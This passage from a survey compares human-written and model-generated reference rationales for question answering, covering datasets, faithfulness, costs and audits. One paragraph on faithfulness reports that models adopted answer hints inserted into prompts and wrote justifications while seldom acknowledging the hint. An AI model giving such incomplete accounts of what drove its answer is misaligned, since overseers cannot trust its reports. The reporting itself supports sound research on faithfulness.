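# Human-written and model-generated reference rationales for question answering: what each offers for training and evaluation

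## What a reference rationale is and what it is used for

A reference rationale is a written explanation of why an answer to a question is right, stored in a dataset with the question and answer. Developers train language models on these rationales, and researchers use them as a standard for scoring model-written explanations. Until about 2021, people wrote most reference rationales. Language models now write many of them, and the two kinds differ in cost, style, typical errors and how easily another model learns from them.

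> **Constructed example.** A sealed glass jar, half full of water, stands on a kitchen scale in the sun. Some of the water evaporates. What does the scale show? (A) less than before, (B) more than before, (C) the same as before, (D) zero. Answer key: C.
>
> **Crowd worker:** The scale shows the same as before when the water evaporates.
>
> **Expert:** 1. Water keeps its mass when it evaporates. 2. The jar is sealed, so no vapour leaves it. 3. The mass on the scale therefore stays the same, and so does the reading (from 1 and 2). A would be right for an open jar.
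>
> **Model:** The water evaporates, so there is less of it, so the scale should show less. Wait, the jar is sealed. The vapour stays inside. But vapour is lighter than water, so maybe the reading still drops a little? No, it is less dense, but 5 grams of water make 5 grams of vapour. Nothing gets in either, so not B. D makes no sense, the jar itself weighs something. So it stays the same. C.

The first rationale is crowd-written, meaning that a paid non-specialist wrote it, in this case in a hurry. It only joins the question to the answer. Some rationales in real datasets are worse. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) includes a crowd-written rationale for a question about the result of applying for a job. The full rationale is "being employed applying for job". Both rationales have answer leakage, which means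 that they state or give away the answer, so a model can copy it without reasoning. A rationale that leaks the answer can still contain useful information. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about where in Spanish-speaking North America to find great coffee. The rationale names Mexico as a large coffee producer, which gives the answer away but also supplies a relevant fact.

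An expert in the subject wrote the second rationale, following an annotation schema, which is a set of rules for what a rationale must contain and how the writer records it. This schema requires separate steps, the earlier steps that a conclusion depends on, and a reason against a tempting wrong option. Other schemas require much less. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and found that some only have annotators highlight words in the input, while others accept free text of any form.

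The third is a model-generated reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. It was not necessarily written to explain anything, but a dataset builder can still store it as a reference rationale.

### Training target and evaluation reference

As a training target, a rationale is text to reproduce. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce given example texts. Call the question x, and split the stored rationale and answer into n tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to yₙ. Training adjusts the model so as to make this loss small:

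L = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

Each p is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the stored text, given the question and the tokens before it. A token adds almost nothing to the loss when its probability is near one, and a lot when it is improbable. No term in the loss depends on whether a sentence is true, so in the jar trace the model learns to write both the false start about the scale showing less and the correction that follows it.

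Dividing L by n and taking the exponential gives the text's perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under that particular model. Text with lower perplexity is closer to what the model would generate itself. The expert's terse steps may well have higher perplexity than the rambling trace, even though they contain no errors. A style mismatch is a difference like this in wording, length, order or explicitness between a reference and a model's own text. In any experiment that compares human and model rationales as training data, a gap in results may therefore come from style rather than content.

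As an evaluation reference, a rationale is a standard of comparison, and nobody has to reproduce its words. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had medical experts write rationales as lists of steps. A second language model, the judge, then reads the explanation under test and decides for each expert step whether the explanation supports it. The score is the reference recall:

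reference recall = reference steps found in the explanation ÷ all reference steps

In one case, a patient develops pneumonia a week into a hospital stay. The expert's rationale has three steps: the blood count and fever suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests hospital-acquired pneumonia, and *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in such patients. The tested model's explanation included the first two steps but named the wrong bacterium, so it scored 2/3 even though the answer was wrong.

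A judge that works this way, using the reference, is a reference-based judge. A reference-free judge is given only the question and the explanation. The version that Zhou and colleagues tested first estimates how many steps the question needs and then counts how many of them the explanation covers, so the numerator and denominator of the fraction are both the judge's own estimates.

How much a recall score means depends on the reference. The jar trace scores 3/3 against the expert's three steps. Its false starts don't lower the score, because recall counts only which reference steps are present. The crowd worker's sentence has only one step, so any explanation that ends in C gets full marks against it. A student who writes "nothing enters or leaves the jar, so its mass cannot change" has given a complete argument, but a strict judge would find the expert's first step missing and give it 2/3.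 Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that where several explanations are plausible and the dataset stores only one, a good explanation can lose marks for being different.

One dataset can serve for both training and evaluation. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 14,489 diagnostic cases from published case reports, trained models on most of them and kept others for testing. They measured recall but not precision (the share of the model's reasons that appear in the reference), because a case report may omit sound reasons that a model gives. A clumsy or partly wrong rationale may still help in training, but an error in an evaluation reference affects the score of every model tested against it.

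### Five things that "a good explanation" can mean

A reference rationale is valid if each step is true and follows from its stated support. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, define the second condition precisely. A step passes their check when its cited premises entail it, which means that no possible situation makes all the premises true and the step false. They translate each step into formal logic and use a solver to search for such a situation. They also check that the premises do not contradict each other, since contradictory premises entail everything. A person's derivation can reach the right conclusion even when a step lacks sufficient support. Suppose the jar expert had written "from 1" at the third step instead of "from 1 and 2". The conclusion would still be true and the answer still C, but the step would fail because water could keep its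 mass and still leave the jar.

Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to a reader. Some readers would accept a fourth invented rationale for the jar: "Vapour weighs less than the water it came from, but in a sealed jar it presses down on the scale and makes up the difference, so C." Its physics is wrong, but it would also pass an answer-consistency check, a common filter that keeps a rationale only if its answer matches the answer key.

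An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the now standard distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they already understood the model, they would not need it. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break it down into testable conditions. One condition is that the steps contribute to the answer. If someone replaces "the vapour stays inside" in the jar trace with its opposite and the model still answers C, that step did not contribute. Another is completeness, which requires the explanation to include every critical cause of the answer.

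Traces are often incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers inserted an answer into the prompt. The models usually adopted it and wrote a justification, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note that such tests may overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also summarizes work which found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the answer. On that evidence, a trace for a long calculation deserves more trust than a trace for the jar question, which a capable model could probably answer without writing anything down. The expert's rationale does not describe any model's computation, so a trace's agreement with it cannot show that the trace is faithful.

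*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines a rationale's usefulness to a reader by a test in which a person answers a question, reads the rationale and answers again. The rationale is useful if a wrong answer becomes right, and not useful if the second answer is wrong. If both answers are right, its usefulness can't be determined. A rationale can be useful by this definition and still be invalid. For example, a rationale about whether Al Capone could have read works of the Harlem Renaissance placed the start of that 1920s movement in the late 1600s, but the reader still arrived at the correct answer, "yes".

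The crowd worker's sentence about the jar would also pass this test, because it gives the answer away. Joshi and colleagues therefore added follow-up questions, some of them altered so that the right answer changes. If the follow-up is about an open jar, the crowd worker's sentence doesn't help the reader answer it, but the expert's steps do. In their data, a rationale's similarity to the stored human rationale was almost unrelated to its usefulness, with a correlation ratio of about 0.04 on one question set and 0.06 on the other. A useful rationale is also not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system without learning anything about how it works.

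A rationale is useful as training text if a model answers better after fine-tuning on it. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested how much this depends on the rationale being valid. They used rules to build short reasoning traces, then made a false version of each with the same form but the wrong question type and the wrong facts. They still followed each false trace with the correct answer. On questions about overlapping dates, a small model (Qwen3-1.7B) answered 63.9% correctly after training on the false traces and 52.9% after training on the true ones. On a set of real search queries, however, it answered 20.3% correctly after training on the false traces and 26.3% after training on the true ones.

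The same study compared the traces' value for training with their readability. Long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave most of the tested models their best accuracy on the date questions, and the rule-built correct traces gave the worst. But readers found the rule-built traces easier to interpret, rating them well above 4 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.4 for the R1 traces. The study used small models and simple reading tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to harder material. Still, the results show that checking a rationale's logic or asking readers to rate it can't replace training a model on it to measure its training value.

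### Who writes them

A crowd worker can write a rationale from scratch, or a model can generate one from the question alone. Much of what researchers use falls between the two, and a dataset's label does not always make this clear. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of science-olympiad problems, describes its rationales as "manually annotated". For problems without a published solution, however, a model first drafted up to 16 solutions each, and the team kept those with the correct final answer. If every draft failed, they showed the model the correct answer and had it write again, which is called answer-conditioned generation. Experienced annotators then corrected the resulting text, filled in missing steps, cut repetition and rewrote whatever was fundamentally flawed. *Building a Human-Verified Clinical Reasoning Dataset via a Human LLM Hybrid Pipeline* (2025) describes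 a similar mixture in medicine, with physicians reviewing model-expanded text over several rounds.

Models also rework reasons that people wrote. In the dataset of Wu and colleagues, a model extracted the reasons as a list from clinicians' case reports. For training, a model then "stitched" the list into a continuous trace. Wu and colleagues had each model stitch the traces for its own training, so that the traces would not include a stronger model's knowledge.

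Even light rewriting can change a text considerably. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) told models to insert reasoning behaviours into human-written solutions and leave the rest unchanged, but the solutions came out shorter on average. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), human explanations of odd scenes averaged 2.29 for specificity on a five-point scale. After GPT-4o reworked them, they averaged 3.63, which is closer to the 3.46 for explanations a model wrote alone than to the score of the human originals.

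Calling a rationale "human" or "model-generated" does not specify who supplied the argument, who chose the words, who checked the result, or whether the writer already knew the answer. Human annotators, too, may be given the answer first. Wiegreffe and Marasović observe that annotators often explain a label somebody else assigned, and that if they doubt the label, their explanation is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". Model-generated rationales can also draw on human writing. In the experiments of Wiegreffe and colleagues, GPT-3 saw the correct answer and between 8 and 24 examples with human-written explanations. A comparison of human and model rationales therefore compares two particular procedures for producing them, and its result holds for those procedures.

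### How the choice arose

For years, most reference rationales came from people. More than 90% of the datasets in Wiegreffe and Marasović's 2021 review relied on human annotation, and crowd workers supplied over 70% of the free-text datasets. Tan, Li and colleagues say in *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (2024) that this dependence on people severely limited the number of rationales. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) cites evidence that annotators' judgments are subjective and inconsistent, and that their explanations sometimes make a model perform worse.

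Large language models ended the shortage of rationales. In 2021, Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 write five candidate explanations per question and asked crowd workers only to judge which were acceptable, which was quicker and cheaper than having them write explanations. According to Tan and colleagues, researchers showed in 2022 that models reason better when they generate their own rationales. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 then began to produce long reasoning traces with every answer, which anyone could collect.

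Some researchers have since gone back to using experts' rationales for evaluation. Zhou and colleagues did so because a model-generated reference may contain wrong medical knowledge or flawed reasoning. Their ten experts produced rationales for 500 questions, which Zhou and colleagues consider enough to test models but too few to train them.

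## How rationales are collected, and what they cost

The annotation schema determines much of what can later be checked in a rationale, and it limits how many rationales a team can afford to collect. In the review by Wiegreffe and Marasović, the largest free-text collection has about 569,000 items, while no collection of structured explanations, which people write under constraints such as a fixed sentence form, reaches 10,000.

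The review also shows that it can be hard to find out what annotators were told, because dataset builders usually summarise their instructions instead of printing them. Some report asking for words "supporting" a label, others for words that are "essential" or "useful", and this wording affects what people mark. Instructions for highlighting typically ask for enough words to support the label, not every word that supports it, so a model can be penalised for highlighting other good evidence. Some highlights were originally collected for another purpose. For MultiRC, a reading test, annotators marked sentences to confirm that each question needed more than one of them, and other researchers later treated these marks as explanations.

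### A free sentence: CoS-E and ECQA

For CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), introduced in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers explained answers to questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Each worker saw a question, its options and the correct answer, highlighted the relevant words in the question, and then used them to write a short explanation of why that answer was the most appropriate. For example, one question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The correct answer is "have fun", and the worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

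Only one worker explained each question, so the quality controls had to be automatic. The web page did not let workers continue if they had highlighted nothing, written fewer than four words, or just copied part of the question or an option. Rajani and colleagues then searched for templated explanations, such as those saying that the answer is the only obvious option, and had workers replace them. The first version of CoS-E has 8,560 explanations for questions with three options, and the second has 10,962 for questions with five.

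These checks catch empty form but not empty content. Sun and colleagues sorted 1,221 rationales from the second version by whether they leak the answer and whether they add background knowledge:

| | Adds background knowledge | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer | 82 (6.72%) | 547 (44.80%) |
| Does not leak it | 59 (4.83%) | 533 (43.65%) |

So 88.45% of the rationales add no knowledge. For example, one rationale for a question about why a person would like a large house is "This word is most relevant". It meets the automatic rules because it has five words and copies nothing from the question. Another, "discount shop retail shop", just meets the four-word minimum.

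Aggarwal and colleagues built ECQA in 2021 to improve on CoS-E's explanations, using the same 10,962 questions. Their schema requires a reason for the right option and a reason against each wrong one. Sun and colleagues print both datasets' rationales for a question about what you wait alongside in a reception area. The CoS-E worker wrote "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area", which restates the question with the answer filled in. The ECQA annotator began with "People waits in a reception area", added that you can't wait along with a motel, hotel, chair or hospital, and ended by saying that people wait together in such places.

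Raters who compared the two datasets on 120 questions found additional background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA rationales and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones. They also found that 83.3% of the ECQA rationales leaked the answer, compared with 43.3% for CoS-E. This is hard to avoid, because a text that rejects four of five options reveals the fifth. Every ECQA rationale also begins with the right option, so a model could learn to pick whichever option the rationale mentions first. Sun and colleagues suggest shuffling the sentences to remove that shortcut, though the rationales would still leak the answer.

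The raters' 30.0% for CoS-E is much higher than the 11.55% in the authors' own sorting, so the exact figure depends on who judges and how. In a stricter test, raters compared the crowd-written rationale with a sentence that only restated the question with its answer. For CoS-E, they preferred the rationale in 3 cases out of 100, the restatement in 5, and neither in 92. For ECQA, they preferred the rationale to a similar restatement in 73 cases out of 100.

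A free sentence has no marked parts, so a later checker can do little more than give it an overall rating. ECQA's schema adds one automatic check, for whether the text mentions every wrong option. But a text can mention an option without giving a reason against it. For example, saying that you can't wait along with a chair rejects the chair without explaining what is wrong with it.

### Derivations tied to a source: QED and R4C

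*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki et al., 2020) removed free writing altogether. It uses Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries paired with Wikipedia passages. For the query "how many seats in university of michigan stadium", the annotator selects the one sentence that answers it, "Its official capacity is 107,601", and marks the number as the answer. The annotator also links "Its" to "university of michigan stadium", because both refer to the same stadium. A program then replaces the linked phrases with X and extracts the pattern that "X's official capacity is ANSWER" answers "how many seats in X".

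This lets a reader check whether the sentence is the right one, whether the linked phrases refer to the same thing, and whether the pattern holds. However, the schema covers fewer cases because it can't represent an answer that depends on several sentences. Three people who co-wrote the QED paper annotated 8,991 question-passage pairs. They found no valid answer in 10% of the passages, and 77% of the remaining pairs fitted the schema. That leaves 6,173 explanations, although Wiegreffe and Marasović's review lists QED with 8,991 instances.

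On 100 shared examples, the annotators, who had designed the QED schema themselves, agreed only 73.9% of the time about whether a pair had a valid answer and could have a QED explanation. When two annotators agreed that it could, they mostly marked the same phrases (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 88.4) and linked them in the same way (84.1).

*R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) has a similar structure, but crowd workers wrote it. Its questions come from HotpotQA, which asks about facts spread over two Wikipedia articles. A worker answered the question, then wrote each reasoning step as a subject, a verb phrase and an object, with a pointer to the sentence it came from. The instructions included good and bad responses to a question about the birthday of Barack Obama's wife. One bad response gives Michelle Obama's birthday but leaves out that she is his wife, a fact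 the instructions describe as "obvious for us" but not for AIs.

Inoue and colleagues controlled quality mainly by screening workers. Only people with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate could take a qualification test, and 45 of the 256 who took it passed. For each question, three workers then wrote one derivation each. The team removed submissions with a wrong answer and kept only questions that still had three derivations. The final dataset has 4,588 questions and 13,764 derivations.

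One question asks where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The derivation has two steps: *Big Stone Gap* "is directed by" Adriana Trigiani, and Adriana Trigiani "is from" Greenwich Village, New York City. But the sentence cited for the second step says Trigiani is based in Greenwich Village, not that she is from there. The citation makes this error easy to find. Two outside experts compared 50 steps with their cited sources and accepted 48. Because the sample is small, the true share of acceptable steps could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%.

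Storing three derivations per question also affects scores. When qualified workers wrote new derivations for 100 questions, their average F1 was 69.0 against a single reference and 75.6 against the closest of three. A model that scores 75 on R4C is therefore about level with a competent person. The workers' verb phrases varied more than their subjects and objects; for example, one worker writes "is in" where another writes "is located in".

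### Trees of premises and links to evidence

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset of trees that link every conclusion to the statements it rests on. A tree starts from known facts, combines them into intermediate conclusions, and ends with the question and its answer restated as one sentence. In one step, the premises are that a light wave reflects when it hits a reflective object and that a mirror is a kind of reflective object. The conclusion is that a light wave reflects when it hits a mirror. A checker can judge whether the two premises are enough to support this conclusion without looking at the rest of the tree.

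Three trained graduate and undergraduate students wrote the trees for 1,840 grade-school science questions. The guidelines required a single inference at each step and all the knowledge a young child would need. A drag-and-drop tool offered relevant facts from an existing collection, and the students could add missing ones. A different annotator then reviewed each step. The dataset has 5,881 steps, an average of 3.2 per tree.

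Under the guidelines, a step is acceptable if its conclusion is something "a person would typically infer". This is looser than the test that Ansari and Liza apply with a logic solver. One sampled step combines "an animal's shell is usually hard" with "something hard can be used for protection" and concludes that "an animal's shell is usually hard for protection". Most readers would accept this step, but a solver should reject it because neither premise states what the shell's hardness is for. If a logical audit of such trees found many failures, part of the reason would be that the auditors used a stricter standard than the writers.

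Separate steps also allow step-by-step scoring, but Dalvi and colleagues found that their automatic score marks some valid trees wrong because it treats the stored tree as the only correct one, apart from reordering. For example, if the reference combines three facts directly into the answer, a model that combines two of them first and then adds the third gets zero for its steps, even though both trees are valid and use the same facts. When people rated 50 model-written trees, they judged 58% to be fully correct, while the automatic comparison gave about 35%.

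*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the expected responses to 1,536 items into 6,411 scoring criteria. Each criterion that contains a medical claim cites the supporting passage in a specific version of a guideline or other document. For example, one item gives a laboratory report and tests whether a model can grade the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease.

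Fourteen clinicians took part. Seven wrote the criteria, three verified the evidence, two settled disputes and two advised on the design. A model-based tool compared each criterion with a collection of about 40,000 documents and returned one of three verdicts: verified, insufficient evidence, or evidence that does not apply to the case. Physicians then revised the material and resubmitted it until it passed. The third verdict catches errors that a citation can hide, such as relying on a genuine recommendation written for a different age group or unit of measurement.

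These links are attached to scoring criteria, not to sentences in a written rationale. Zhao and colleagues also merged or split criteria that depended on one another, so a grader could judge each one alone. This simplifies scoring but loses the connections between steps that an entailment tree records. Requiring evidence also affects scores. Across ten models, the average score was 0.366 for applying evidence to a patient and 0.165 for matching evidence, which required a response to name its source. The prompts had not asked for sources, so a response could reach the right conclusion and still lose those points.

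### Judging explanations that already exist

Some annotation schemas collect judgments instead of explanations. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of human labels for the steps of model-written solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. Annotators marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was not, and neutral if the case was unclear. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. It is mainly used to train a reward model, which scores new solutions one step at a time.

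Lightman and colleagues supervised each solution only up to its first mistake. This works for a solution that stays wrong after that mistake, but less well for a reasoning trace that corrects itself. In the jar trace, "so the scale should show less" would get a negative label, and the correction that follows would get none.

In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) collected overall ratings of explanations under detailed rules. Their schema has three types of explanation. A commentary states a choice and a reason, a justification adds evidence, and an argument also adds emotional appeals or qualifying language. The rater then answers yes or no on up to eight qualities, including grammar, conciseness, coherence and plausibility, and an explanation that fails on any of them counts as "bad".

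The CUBE dataset has about 26,000 explanations of answers to commonsense, logical-fallacy, reading and essay-grading questions. Six models wrote 24,000 of them and seven people wrote 2,420. Two experts and GPT-4o rated 920 explanations, and GPT-4o alone rated another 4,140, so most have no rating. The models' badly rated explanations failed mainly on conciseness, while people's more often failed on coherence.

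Two rated examples show a limit of this schema. In the question, someone urges Luke to eat sheep's brains by mentioning starving children. The explanation rated good calls the reason subjective and invalid. The explanation rated bad correctly identifies an appeal to emotion, but fails on conciseness because it repeats details from the question. A student learning about fallacies would get more from the second explanation. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues acknowledge that their rules do not directly assess the quality of the reasoning.

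### Having a model write the rationales

Generating rationales with a model usually starts with a prompt, often containing a few examples. The model writes several rationales for each question, a program filters them, usually with an answer-consistency check, and people spot-check the rest. Details vary with the purpose. For example, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues gave their models examples but kept explanations of wrong answers to study them too.

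Generating many samples helps most with questions of middling difficulty. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 32 attempts, that is 81% for p = 0.05 and 28% for p = 0.01. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) selected 417 problems from a US mathematics competition that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had failed to solve in 32 attempts. For such problems, the pipeline produces nothing unless the builder uses a stronger model or shows the model an answer or solution. Without that help, a filtered dataset will have too few rationales for the questions its generating model finds hardest.

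Spot-checks of single steps can also miss how often whole rationales contain errors, because small error rates add up over several steps. If 96% of steps are sound and errors are independent, a three-step rationale is free of errors 88% of the time, and a twenty-step trace 44% of the time. A builder who checks single steps and reports that 96% are sound may therefore have a dataset in which most long rationales contain a mistake.

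### What a verified rationale costs

The price of writing a rationale is only part of its cost. Some rationales fail the filters, and people have to check those that remain. Let w be the price of writing one rationale, a the share that survives the automatic filters, c the price of a human check, and b the share that the final dataset keeps after that check. Then:

cost per verified rationale = (w/a + c) / b

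Inoue and colleagues report enough detail to calculate the cost of the part of R4C intended for evaluation. They assigned three workers to each of 3,000 questions and paid 30 cents per derivation, or $2,700 in total. Of the 9,000 derivations, 7,623 passed the filters. Three more workers then judged whether each of these was enough to answer the question. At 15 cents per worker, checking cost 45 cents per derivation and about $3,430 in total, or 56% of the spending. The final set has 6,627 derivations, so each verified one cost about 93 cents, about three times the price of writing it.

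This estimate assumes that rejected submissions were paid for, and it excludes the qualification test, Amazon's fees and the researchers' time. Checkers approved 95.2% of the derivations, but more than the other 4.8% were lost at this last stage, because each question needed three derivations and one failure could also remove two good ones.

The same formula gives the savings from having a model write the rationales. If generated tokens cost $10 per million and a rationale takes 1,000 tokens, w is one cent. If half the rationales pass an answer-consistency check and the human check works as it did for R4C, each verified rationale costs about 54 cents. Writing is then 30 times cheaper, but a verified rationale costs only about 40% less. Builders make the large savings by checking only a small sample of rationales, or none. Inoue and colleagues checked only 1,000 questions in their own training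 data.

Expert writing costs more up front. EntailmentBank took about 600 paid hours, or 20 minutes per question including review. Dalvi and colleagues do not give an hourly wage, but at an assumed $20 an hour, each entailment tree would cost about $6.50.

Mendes and colleagues give a much higher figure, writing that expert solutions to hard problems "could cost upwards of $1,000 per sample". They cite a June 2025 Scientific American article, *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, which does not contain that figure. It reports a $7,500 reward for each new problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. Inventing such a problem is a different and rarer achievement than explaining an answer.

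The research institute Epoch AI's job advertisement, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, offered from $300 for the easiest acceptable questions up to $1,000 for the hardest. Here too, the price is for a question, and $1,000 is the maximum. Neither source supports $1,000 as the usual minimum for a written rationale. Mendes and colleagues took their solutions from a community wiki and, with permission, from a mathematics coach's website, rather than paying such prices.

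Models can also be expensive when the problems are hard enough. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, groups of models working on research-level mathematics sometimes cost almost $1,000 to run and still got the answer wrong.

| What the money or time bought | Cost | Checking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd-written derivation | $0.30 | $0.45 extra | Inoue and colleagues |
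| One verified derivation | about $0.93 | included | calculated from Inoue and colleagues |
| One model-generated rationale of 1,000 tokens | $0.01 | not included | assumed price |
| One expert-written entailment tree | about 20 minutes | included | Dalvi and colleagues |
| One original mathematics question | $300 to $1,000 | not stated | Epoch AI |
| One problem that o4-mini could not solve | $7,500 | not stated | Scientific American |
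| Some failed model attempts at research-level mathematics | almost $1,000 | not stated | Scientific American |

Expensive data still needs checking. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

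### When the crowd worker uses a model

Paying a person does not guarantee a human-written text. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records, which show when text is pasted in, and a classifier trained to recognise model-written summaries. The study was small, and summarising is easy to hand over to a model, but explaining a given answer is just as easy to hand over.

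In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a model when the instructions did not mention models. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. The model-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. Summaries from workers asked not to use a model contained fewer of the important keywords. A builder who rewards quality alone may therefore select the workers who use models.

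The controls described above would not catch model-written rationales. A current model could pass R4C's qualification test, choose the right answer and point to the correct sentences, and its text would easily meet CoS-E's four-word minimum. CoS-E, R4C, QED, ECQA and EntailmentBank all date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so their rationales are fairly safe to treat as human-written. Rationales crowdsourced since then need evidence, such as keystroke records or supervised writing, before they can be labeled "human".

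## Audits of human-written references

Even a careful writer can leave a premise out of a rationale, cite the wrong premise or state something false. Auditors look for these defects in the stored rationales, not in models' explanations.

### Explanations as logical arguments

*Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas, 2021) audits three datasets of human explanations that researchers treat as a gold standard. WorldTree explains answers to multiple-choice science questions in about six sentences each, and its builders did not use crowd workers. QASC is also multiple-choice, and each of its explanations consists of two facts that crowd workers picked from an existing collection. In e-SNLI, crowd workers wrote a sentence explaining why one statement implies another.

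The auditors first turned each item into a set of premises and a conclusion. The premises were the sentences of the explanation, along with any background in the question. The conclusion was the question with the correct answer filled in. They then translated everything into first-order logic, a notation that makes words such as "all", "some" and "not" explicit. Finally, an annotator judged whether the premises entail the conclusion and chose one of five classes:

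| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and every premise is needed | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.4% |
| Valid, but with redundant premises | 26.5% | 7.8% | 31.4% |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would fix it | 38.8% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| Invalid because of a logical error | 6.1% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| No discernible argument | 16.3% | 35.3% | 9.8% |
| **All invalid explanations** | **61.2%** | **74.5%** | **37.3%** |

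One WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment. The answer is seed type. The explanation is that seed type is inherited, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. This explanation has two gaps. First, it doesn't state that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics, though Valentino and colleagues were willing to read it that way. Second, no sentence connects the environment to *changes* in the environment, which the question is about. Because of the second gap, they classed the explanation as missing a plausible premise.

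One QASC explanation uses the fact that chordates and vertebrates both have a closed circulatory system as evidence that chordates are vertebrates. This is a logical error, because two groups can share a feature without one belonging to the other. The stored answer is also wrong, since vertebrates are a subgroup of chordates.

Another QASC explanation is meant to show that plants require animals for reproduction. Its two facts are that plants need seed dispersal and that animals probably disperse seeds. To reach its conclusion, the explanation would also need the premise that nothing else disperses seeds. That premise is false, so the auditors found no discernible argument.

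On average, 57.7% of the explanations were invalid, but this figure depends heavily on how one treats omissions. If an explanation may leave out a plausible premise, as people do in ordinary conversation, 78% of the WorldTree sample, 47% of the QASC sample and 80% of the e-SNLI sample are acceptable. QASC therefore does poorly by either standard, while the WorldTree explanations that fail the stricter one mostly do so because their writers took background knowledge for granted.

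The exact rates are uncertain. Valentino and colleagues report sampling 100 explanations per dataset, but their percentages correspond to samples of 49 for WorldTree and 51 for each of the others. With 38 invalid explanations out of 51, the true rate for QASC could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 84%. Their discussion also gives QASC's invalid rate as 62.74%, which does not match the sum of their invalid classes. The two annotators chose the same class for only 70–75% of the examples they both labeled, so the classification is partly a matter of judgment.

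The same audit checked whether explanations rule out competing answers. In 49% of the QASC sample and 27% of the WorldTree sample, more than one option was plausible and the explanation gave no reason to prefer the one marked correct. QASC's wrong options came from an automatic procedure designed to make the questions harder for models, which sometimes produced a second reasonable answer.

Translating explanations into logic by hand takes trained people a long time, so later researchers used language models. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024), a model translates an explanation into logic, a theorem prover looks for a proof, and the model uses the prover's feedback to revise the explanation. Within ten rounds, GPT-4 improved validity by 48% on e-SNLI, 43% on QASC and 35% on WorldTree. However, low initial validity often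 came from syntax errors in the model's translations, which stopped the prover from finding a proof. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) reduced translation errors by adding a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and repaired many more WorldTree explanations. Because an automatic audit can fail a sound explanation over a translation error, a careful audit has to distinguish these errors from flaws in the explanation itself.

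### P-FOLIO: derivations that cite their premises

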